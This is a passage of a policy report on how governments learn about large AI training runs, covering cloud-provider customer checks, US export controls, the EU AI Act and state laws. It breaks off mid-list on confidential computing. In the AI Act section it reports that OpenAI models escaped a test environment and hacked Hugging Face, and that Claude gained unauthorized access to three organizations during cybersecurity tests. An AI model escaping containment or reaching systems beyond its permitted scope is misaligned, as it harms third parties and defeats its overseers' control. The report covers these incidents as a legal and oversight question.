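| Verifier | Checks identities, kinds of job and amounts of compute | Likely for large runs, but not for details of code or data |
| Enforcer | Limits or refuses compute | High for a whole account, but not for one model within it |

Security matters less for monitoring a training run than for protecting the model afterward. If someone steals the weights, it helps little that the government knows who trained them.

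Verification requires more of a cloud provider than record keeping does. A record keeper stores data that may be needed later, for example to find out who was responsible for an accident, while a verifier compares the data with what the customer has declared. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky customers and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. Providers would report serious mismatches to the regulator.

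As an enforcer, a provider could withhold the chips needed for a run above the threshold until the developer showed a government receipt proving it had given notice of the run. This would make concealment difficult from the start. If a problem appeared later, the provider could reduce the customer's capacity or stop the suspicious job before closing the account. Heim and colleagues treat enforcement as separate from verification. For instance, a provider might act on information from an intelligence agency, or might find a violation and leave the response to the authorities.

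### What the scheme takes from banking

Many of these duties already exist in banking. Under the Bank Secrecy Act and later amendments, US banks must identify their customers and those customers' beneficial owners, assess each customer's risk, examine riskier customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim adapted each of these duties for compute providers. They also treated the history of the banking rules as a warning, because compliance was poor for years and then became very expensive.

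From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duty, and few banks complied. In 1985, regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reports from other banks rose sharply. Egan and Heim conclude that a regulator should be willing to impose substantial penalties early. They also suggest paying whistleblowers, since a provider's employees may be the only people who know it is ignoring its duties.

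When banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers avoided the reports by splitting their money into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring. A developer could split a training run in a similar way by renting 38,000 H100s for 30 days from each of three providers in turn, moving its saved weights each time. Each provider would see a total of about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of a 10^26 threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to monitor the rate of use as well as the total. In this example, each provider would see a cluster fast enough to reach the threshold in 90 days.

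The providers could also compare customer lists, though US antitrust law may restrict competitors from doing so. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies identify the customers they share without revealing the others. They asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance on what providers could lawfully exchange.

Shell companies are a third problem, one familiar to banks. Egan and Heim hoped that cloud providers too would benefit from a US rule, then due in January 2024, requiring companies to disclose their beneficial owners to the Treasury. The Treasury exempted US companies from the rule in March 2025, so providers would now have to do more of the work of identifying owners themselves.

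### The US proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department's proposed rule for infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers is the closest the US government has come to this scheme. It combined the customer checks from Executive Order 13984, which targeted foreign hackers, with the reports on foreign customers' training runs that Executive Order 14110 called for.

Under the proposal, US providers would have had to run a written customer identification program and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would have collected the names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses of foreign customers and beneficial owners. This duty would have applied to all foreign accounts, however small, unless the Commerce Department had exempted the provider for having a program to deter abuse.

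The part on AI was much narrower. A provider would have had to report within 15 days of learning of a transaction that could allow a foreign customer to train a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The report would have covered who the customer was, how many operations the run was expected to take, when it would start and finish, which chips it used and how the customer protected the model's weights. Executive Order 14110 set the initial threshold for such a model at 10^26 training operations on a large, fast cluster.

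Of the US rules discussed here, only this rule would have made cloud providers tell the government about particular training runs. But it left out US customers, whose runs could be just as dangerous, so Heim and colleagues proposed extending identity checks to domestic developers of frontier models. It also gave the government no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer's training run because of what the finished model might do. The Commerce Department could restrict accounts or whole jurisdictions only where there was a pattern of malicious cyber activity.

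Most of the criticism was about identifying ordinary foreign customers. According to Heim and colleagues, critics doubted that this would stop hackers, worried about privacy, and feared that foreign customers would leave US providers. These objections, like NSTAC's earlier ones to customer identification, are weaker when applied to the AI reports.

The Commerce Department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require the AI reports but left Executive Order 13984 in place, so the department could still require providers to identify their customers. It does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

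Executive Order 14110 also required companies, including cloud providers, to report the existence and location of any cluster they owned that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had networking above 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed at 16-bit precision takes about 100,000 H100s, more than twice the number needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 34% utilization. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of frontier training.

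### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which dealt mainly with developers but also covered operators of computing clusters. It defined a cluster by the same speeds as the executive order. An operator would have had duties whenever a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model," which for new models initially meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

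The operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. Each time the customer returned for more compute on that scale, the operator would have had to validate the information and repeat the assessment. It would also have had to record the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times. The operator would have had to keep its compliance records for seven years, and the state attorney general could have requested them. It would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models.

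In some respects, this went further than the federal proposal, because it covered US customers as well as foreign ones and required a working means of shutdown. But the attorney general would have received the records only on request, so the state might have learned of a run long after it ended. The definition of a cluster also excluded some data centers large enough to train a covered model. The operator of a data center with 40,000 H100s would have had no duties under this section, because the chips' combined speed would have fallen below the threshold even at 8-bit precision.

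Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and he did not single out the duties on cluster operators. California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53, left those duties out.

### Customer checks as a condition for exporting chips

Since then, the US government has introduced customer checks for cloud providers mainly through export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers these controls, measures chips by their total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of each operation. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, TPP is about 989.5 × 16, or 15,832.

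The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, lets US exporters seek case-by-case review when selling certain chips to China and Macau. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 is the best-known example. The bureau previously applied a presumption of denial to these applications, and it still does if the exporter fails to meet a list of conditions.

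Several of the conditions concern remote users. The exporter must describe to the bureau the buyer's know-your-customer procedures, which have to keep out military users, weapons programs and other prohibited parties. It must also list any intended IaaS customers located in, or with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer weights trained on those chips to anyone not named in the application, unless the bureau agrees.

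The list of remote users gives officials the names of customers before the chips leave the United States, which billing records alone would not. But it lists the customers the buyer intends to serve, and the conditions don't require the buyer to report how much compute each customer later uses or when one begins a large run. The information also passes from the buyer to the exporter before it reaches the government. The bureau says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the exporter's certifications, which matters when the data center is in China and the exporter depends on its customer for the facts.

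### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The January rule dealt with chips going to China, but Chinese companies could still rent advanced US chips in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia. Egan and Heim had described this gap in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to close it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this second rule took effect on November 19, three days after its release, with comments open until January 19, 2027.

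Export rules complicate the argument that agreements are faster than law. They are exempt from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and wait for comments, so the government can act within days of deciding what to do, although the decision took three years in this case.

#### Who needs a license

A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data center that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a US list of 22 arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. The requirement covers data centers in any foreign country, including those that US companies operate. The bureau decides applications case by case.

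The duty starts with chip and server sellers but also covers cloud providers. If a data center that already has its chips begins to serve these companies above the threshold, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer. The operator then needs a license even if it had no part in importing the hardware, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Lawyers dispute whether the bureau has this authority. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the dispute to the bureau's statements in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls.

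The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that a license may be necessary when a customer from another country trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides it with models. Suppose a data center in Malaysia rents 300 H100s to a Chinese retailer and 500 to a Singaporean startup that is training a model for a Chinese bank. Neither customer exceeds the threshold alone, but together they have about 12.7 million TPP. The data center needs a license under WilmerHale's reading, which counts all the access that covered companies receive.

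An older control can apply below the threshold. Since 2023, companies have needed a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" from one of the listed countries. The bureau now interprets this to include exports to a data center where such an entity remotely uses more than 50% of the computing power. If a Chinese company rented 400 of the 600 H100s in a small data center, it would have about half of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, but the seller would still have needed a license. The bureau says this was always the rule and advises companies that broke it to report themselves.

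#### Linked data centers

A provider can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between "linked data centers," because the bureau adds their capacity together. These are separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link between them is enough. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each for Chinese customers would count as 800 chips and exceed the limit, although each would stay below it if the sites were unconnected. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing they provide to covered customers from the rest.

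A Chinese company might still rent just under the limit from many unconnected data centers. That would be useful for inference or for training many small models, but much less useful for one very large run, which needs fast links.

#### Knowledge and customer records

The license requirement depends on what the seller knows, but "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by asking no questions. The seller must obtain information about the data center's own customer checks, including whether people or companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data center refuses or can't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. An article in the National Law Review (2026) describes this due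 diligence as "two layers deep," because the seller must know its customer's customers.

After this check, a seller that ships without a license has to warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need the bureau's permission, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026). The seller should also keep the records of the data center's checks in case the bureau asks for them.

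This differs from the arrangement Egan and Heim proposed, in which the cloud provider collects the information and reports risky customers to the government. Under the November rule, the provider shows its customer checks to a chip seller, and it has an incentive to cooperate because it can't easily buy chips otherwise. There are few sellers and the providers badly want their chips, so this pressure could be effective. But most of the resulting records stay with private companies unless the bureau requests them.

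#### The 90-day period

Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to the covered companies must obtain a license to continue by about February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or they may face restrictions on future exports. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, although the bureau seems to have the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in mind. The rule also doesn't identify which existing prohibition the license would lift. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day period.

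#### The exemption for recommender systems

A data center doesn't need the new license for computing power that it provides only for a "commercial recommender system," such as the software an online store uses to suggest products or a social media company uses to rank posts. The system must be designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest things to users, and it must not generate new content. Companies that rely on the exemption have to file a report with the bureau.

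The bureau's reason for the exemption is that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. Checking whether a model qualifies is difficult, because the measurements discussed earlier don't reliably show whether it will recommend videos or write text. In practice, the exemption will probably depend on contracts and on what customers declare.

#### How much training the threshold allows

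The threshold is far below what a frontier training run needs. National Law Review calculates that a data center exceeds it with 758 Nvidia H100 chips, 334 of the newer B200s or 223 B300s. The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing, which would have allowed each customer more than twice as much total processing performance (TPP) a year without a license.

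Dividing 12,000,000 TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 34% utilization, a customer would get about 2.6 × 10^17 useful operations per second and need about 12 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Reaching the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 15 months. In 90 days, the customer could complete a run of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The cluster of 38,000 H100s that could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days has about 600 million TPP, 50 times the limit. If the government had wanted only to detect frontier training runs, it could have set the limit much higher and covered far fewer data centers. Such a low limit makes more sense as a cap on computing capacity in general. A few hundred chips can run a capable model for many users or train a smaller one, and the bureau's stated concerns include running models for military and intelligence purposes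 as well as training them.

#### What the government learns

The bureau will receive license applications from companies that serve Chinese and other covered customers, and reports from those that use the recommender exemption. It will also receive monthly reports on some chip shipments. The rule separately requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports the parties, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date of each transaction.

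These documents will give officials better information about who has advanced chips outside the United States and who may rent them. They don't require anyone to report that a training run has started, how many operations it will take or what model it will produce, all of which the unfinished 2024 proposal covered in some form. A data center with a license could host a very large run for a Chinese customer without a separate notice, unless the bureau made notice a condition of the license.

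The rule also doesn't apply to data centers inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. According to National Law Review, its terms therefore don't cover computing power rented from a US facility, even by a Chinese company. The rule doesn't require a cloud provider in Texas to tell the government when a US developer begins a training run of 10^26 FLOP, either. The legal duties it puts on cloud providers and their suppliers control who gets computing capacity, but the government would still need another source of information about the training runs themselves.

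## The case for legal duties on AI developers

The developer is the most direct source of information about a training run. It chooses the data, the chips and the size of the model, and it knows what the run is for. A cloud provider can infer only some of this from bills and power readings.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists information a developer could give a government before a large training run begins, including the expected dates and compute, the training data, the capabilities the developer expects, the cluster's location and owner, the security measures, and the teams that will test the model for dangerous abilities. Governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's announcement. With notice, testers could plan their work for the end of the run, and security agencies could help protect the cluster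 from spies. Belfield expects reporting to cost little compared with the run itself, because a company already has this information by the time it starts training.

A duty on developers also covers runs that a duty on cloud providers can miss, such as those in a developer's own data center. If a developer splits a run among several providers, it still knows the total compute and would have to report it.

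Another reason to regulate the developer is that it is responsible for how a model is trained and tested, while the cloud provider only supplies the machines. If a finished model helps someone attack a power grid, investigators will want to know how the developer did that work. The developer can also respond to a problem by changing the training data, adding safeguards or delaying the release, whereas a provider can do little except cut off the chips. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, add that mandatory reports of safety tests could deter developers from rushing, because outsiders would see the results.

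Developers may object that such reports would expose their costs and release dates to competitors. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose that developers send details of current and upcoming runs only to governments, and share safety findings more widely. They want the office that receives the reports to have strong information security, technical skill, legal authority and independence. They acknowledge that governments would need time to build this capacity.

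### Checking what developers report

A developer that wants to avoid attention can understate the size of a run or leave it out of its reports. Officials can catch some false reports by comparing the figures with one another, since Belfield notes that training time, compute, data and expected capability should be consistent. For language models, a common rule of thumb is:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

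Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word in the training data), with about two to run the token through the model and about four to trace the error back. Suppose a developer reports 2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data. Multiplying six by the number of weights and the number of tokens gives 3.6 × 10^25, so a regulator should ask the developer to explain the difference. The explanation may be innocent, since some models use only part of their weights for each token.

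This check works best against mistakes and careless lies. A developer that knows the formula can choose false figures that are consistent with one another, so officials need evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's bills. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats required reporting by cloud providers and by developers as one policy, not as alternatives.

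When a developer owns its data center, the nearest substitutes for a cloud provider's records are the utility's electricity records, chip sales, satellite images and employees willing to come forward. The first three can show that the developer has a large cluster, but they reveal much less about what it computed there.

### Executive Order 14110

The United States tried placing a legal reporting duty on AI developers in October 2023. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, public health or safety, for example by making it easier to build weapons. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

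Companies had to report ongoing and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Because the duty covered planned training, the government received notice before a run as well as during it.

The order's cluster reports also had to state total computing power, and officials could learn of a new site from them before anyone had trained a model there. In September 2024, Colossus 1's computing speed was almost exactly at the order's reporting threshold for clusters at 16-bit precision and well above it at 8-bit.

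For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was only 10^23 operations. ESM3, a protein model that the US startup EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about ten times that much compute. A developer could reach the threshold in 90 days with about 38 H100s, at the 34% utilization assumed earlier. Many customers rent a few dozen chips, so a cloud provider would have little chance of noticing such a run, and only the developer could reliably tell that the rule applied.

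#### The Defense Production Act and the quarterly reports

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from companies about industries important to national defense. The administration therefore did not have to wait for Congress. Critics argued that Congress had meant the law to secure military supplies and industrial capacity, not to supervise private software research.

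Kolt and colleagues noted that the order listed topics for the reports but did not specify exactly what they must contain. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required US companies to notify it each quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a sufficiently large cluster, or if they planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to meet the criteria.

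Some of the questions would have been about cybersecurity. The bureau argued, in a passage Belfield quotes, that the government could hardly rely on a model that hostile actors might disable or manipulate.

The six-month window would usually have given officials notice before training, because companies plan large runs well in advance. But a company that decided quickly could have started and finished a run between quarterly reports. The reports for the first two quarters would have been due on April 15 and July 15. If a company with 100,000 idle H100s had decided on April 16 to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, it could have finished in late May, about seven weeks before it had to tell the bureau.

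The proposal was still not final when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ending the instruction behind it.

#### What is known about the reports

The public knows very little about what AI developers have reported to the government. In January 2024, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report to the Commerce Department, which ran a pilot survey later that year. The government has not published the number of reports, their contents or the names of the companies. The Act also protects information that companies submit in confidence.

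Developers may have had few runs to report. Grok 3, the first notable model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, came out less than a month after the order was revoked, so xAI almost certainly did most of the training while the order was in force. It is not public whether xAI reported the run, which makes it hard to judge how well the duty worked.

### The European Union's AI Act

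The EU's AI Act places legal duties on the developer, which it calls the "provider" of a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk," meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must assess and reduce these risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A panel of independent experts can also alert the Commission to a model, which may lead to a designation (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

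The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold or of learning that it will. The second condition matters because 38,000 H100s at 34% utilization can reach the threshold in about nine days. If the two weeks began only once the threshold was crossed, a run slightly above it would be over long before the Commission heard of it.

The Act's preamble closes most of this gap by stating that developers have to allocate chips in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines go further and call for developers to estimate training compute before the main training run starts. Developers can multiply the number of chips by their speed, utilization and running time, or use the formula based on weights and tokens, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%. If a developer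 follows the guidelines, the notice should arrive before training or in its first two weeks.

The notice can be brief, since it only has to show that the model meets the condition and doesn't have to name the data center or cloud provider. But developers must keep technical documentation that includes the compute and training time, and the Commission can ask for it.

#### Powers since August 2026

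In the first year of these duties, the Commission could not enforce them and could access models only with the developer's consent. The EU's cybersecurity agency could test Anthropic's Mythos only after months of negotiation, according to an AFP report in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. The US government had also tightly restricted the model's distribution abroad.

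Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials evaluating a model to request its source code, its weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the officials examined. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

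These powers let officials test a developer's claims against the model, which Executive Order 14110 did not provide for. They are less useful for discovering a training run, because officials can only evaluate a model they already know exists. They also apply to the developer, so the Commission can't use them to obtain billing records from a cloud provider.

By October, the Commission had sent companies more than 30 requests for information, on subjects from copyright to cybersecurity, AFP reported. The unit in charge had 36 people at the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

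### Does the AI Act apply before release?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of how far this exemption goes. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during cybersecurity tests.

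OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission before they told the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that they also handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The companies replied on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6, and formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

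Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He considered it a stretch to say that an agent that escapes during development has been put into service. In the same report, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped write the Act, agree with Scannell that it doesn't cover development and testing, but they think lawmakers should close this gap.

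The Act's text partly supports both sides. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions," and an agent that breaks into a real company's servers is certainly acting outside the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an accidental escape doesn't qualify. The Commission has a better argument in the duties for models with systemic risk, which explicitly cover risks from a model's development.

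The notification rule also counts against a very broad exemption. It requires developers to give notice as soon as they know a model will cross the threshold, which is normally long before release. If the Act didn't apply at all until release, the rule would have almost no effect. A defender of the exemption could answer that the notice is a special duty for developers preparing to sell a model in the EU, and that everything else they do before release remains exempt.

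That answer does not cover models that a company trains and uses only internally. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, or once people in the EU use its output. Even if this is correct, a company could finish a large training run in the United States and study the model for months before any European duty clearly applied. According to the Commission official, officials would step in only if something went wrong and affected the EU market.

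### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Lawmakers made these summaries confidential late in the process, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025).

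Developers don't have to disclose a training run in any of these documents. The report on a new model comes after training, and the summaries may reveal a model that is in internal use but not yet released. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The state could therefore learn of a run in progress if such an incident occurred during it.

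California's SB 53 follows the principle of "trust but verify" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies are supposed to check it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state attorney general.

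A year later, *Trust but Verify* (2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took a more favorable view of the law, calling it a critical first step. It also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. These findings support the objection about verification, because a state that lacks evaluators has to rely mostly on what companies disclose.

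New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like SB 53, it doesn't require notice when a run starts, so New York will usually learn about a model after training. According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

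### Disclosing how AI builds new models

Several proposals from 2026 would make developers disclose how they use AI to develop more AI. Models now write much of the code for new models and run many of the experiments, and some researchers expect this to speed up progress sharply. A notice that gives only the compute and dates of a training run would not reveal this use of AI.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August by Fist, Khan and colleagues, surveyed the bills then before Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, stating whether internal use was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover internal models that show, without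 prompting, that they can substantially speed up or automate AI research. If a developer tested saved versions of a model during training, this bill could lead to a report before the run ended. The FRONTIER Act's summaries would normally come after training, though possibly before release.

Fist and colleagues support legal duties to manage risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They want companies to publish how far they have automated their research, but would not compel them to. They think the commercial and security risks of publishing this are manageable, except for some breakthroughs that foreign competitors don't know about.

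In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed going further by requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Regular disclosures could warn officials, before a training run, that a developer's research was accelerating. Officials would still need a separate notice, like the one in the AI Act, to learn when the run began.

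## Whom each arrangement requires the public to trust

A notice that a training run has started is only as reliable as the company that sends it. Each of the three arrangements requires someone to take another party's word about facts they can't see.

| Who must trust whom | Cooperation by cloud providers | Mandate on cloud providers | Mandate on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and provider | Officials trust the provider to report what it agreed to, without a penalty if it doesn't | Officials trust its reports but can inspect and fine it | Officials need the provider only as a check on the developer |
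| Provider and customer | The provider trusts the customer's declaration where measurements leave doubt | The same, after a compulsory identity check | Neither has to report on the other |
| Customer and government | The customer trusts officials to keep to the agreement | The customer relies on limits in the law | Officials trust the developer's figures, and the developer trusts them to keep its plans secret |
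| The public | Trusts the companies and officials, often under unpublished terms | Trusts the regulator to inspect providers | Trusts the regulator to test developers' figures |

The public has the least access to the evidence. The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the public can't tell from the list which models officials have missed. The US framework for testing models is secret, so outsiders can't judge whether developers are following it.

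How much the public must trust a provider also depends on how much the provider may decide for itself. Heim and colleagues suggest that, to protect privacy, providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would keep most customer data away from the government, but officials would never see the cases a provider had dismissed. A duty to report a few fixed facts about every large run, such as its dates and chip-hours, would leave the provider less discretion.

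### Cloud companies with a stake in their customers

The main conflict of interest is that many cloud providers gain when their customers train larger models. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs and owns. It also rents chips to Anthropic, a competitor in which it held about 14% in early 2025, according to court filings. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024 and supplies it with chips that Amazon designs.

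After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. New share issues, including Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, have since changed the percentages. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that developers in such partnerships had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services.

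A provider can also depend on a developer without owning any of it. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, earned 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. Oracle signed a contract in 2025 to supply OpenAI with computing worth a reported $300 billion over about five years.

Google, Meta and SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, train mainly on their own chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent, so an outside provider could check two of the five leading US developers. This count is rough because developers rarely publish where they trained a particular model, and some use both owned and rented chips. Meta, for example, signed contracts in 2025 to rent from Google and CoreWeave. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a recent example of a rented run. The philosopher Wesley Holliday said in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained it at the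 Stargate site in Texas, where Oracle supplies the chips.

Heim and colleagues warn that close partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting," because both profit from rapid progress. Both companies have little reason to lie if officials only keep an honest report on file, but much more if the report can delay a model by months.

A legal duty to report keeps honest providers from losing customers to less careful ones, but it doesn't remove a provider's financial interest in the developer. The law can only penalize providers for acting on that interest, and the penalty has to be large. Renting 38,000 H100s for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour costs about $164 million. If an honest report would lose the provider that income, and inspectors catch one false report in ten, the fine must exceed $1.6 billion to make lying unprofitable on average. A provider with a 10% stake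 in a developer worth $500 billion has more to lose, since a 1% fall in the developer's value would cost it $500 million.

### Oversight of the providers

For these reasons, Heim and colleagues want governments to regulate the providers too. Their first remedy is spot checks, supported by a registry of chip sales. If sellers reported shipping 120,000 chips to a provider whose declared clusters contained 70,000, officials could ask about the other 50,000 without seeing any customer's data. Spot checks are less effective when the provider has made a judgment, such as classifying a job as inference.

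Private firms already inspect cloud providers to some extent. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, rates AI clouds by running tests as a customer would. It also interviews providers and their customers about topics such as networking, storage and monitoring. A regulator could commission similar tests and also get access to records that customers don't see.

Governments could also license providers, as they do the operators of other critical infrastructure. The regulator could then threaten to withdraw a provider's license, but withdrawing Microsoft's or Amazon's would disrupt the hospitals, banks and public agencies that use their services. Heim and colleagues also suggest making access to advanced chips depend on compliance. This threat is more credible because it would restrict a provider's growth without cutting off existing customers.

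A whistleblower scheme matters most where the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners. Existing protection is incomplete. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers when they report dangers, but not employees of companies that only rent out chips.

Separation is the only one of these remedies that would remove the conflict. In the longer term, Heim and colleagues want rules that keep providers independent enough of their customers, and they suggest using antitrust law to limit the partnerships whose members have the strongest incentives to collude. Such rules could make Microsoft sell its shares in OpenAI, though it would still want OpenAI's business. Separating Google's data centers from its AI research would mean breaking up the company. A milder version would put the compute records in the hands of a unit that answers to the regulator and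 has no share in the developer's profits, much as banks separate compliance staff from sales staff. This would cost less than a breakup, but the unit's staff would still work for the company.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing, which lets a customer prove facts about a hidden job, could make some of this trust unnecessary. The job runs in a "trusted execution environment," a protected area of a chip that other software on the machine can't read. NVIDIA's H100 has one, as do recent server processors from AMD and Intel. A developer could use it to prove the size of a training run as follows:

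1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate that lets others recognize the chip's signature.
2. The developer loads its encrypted program and data into the protected area, together with a small program that counts operations.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
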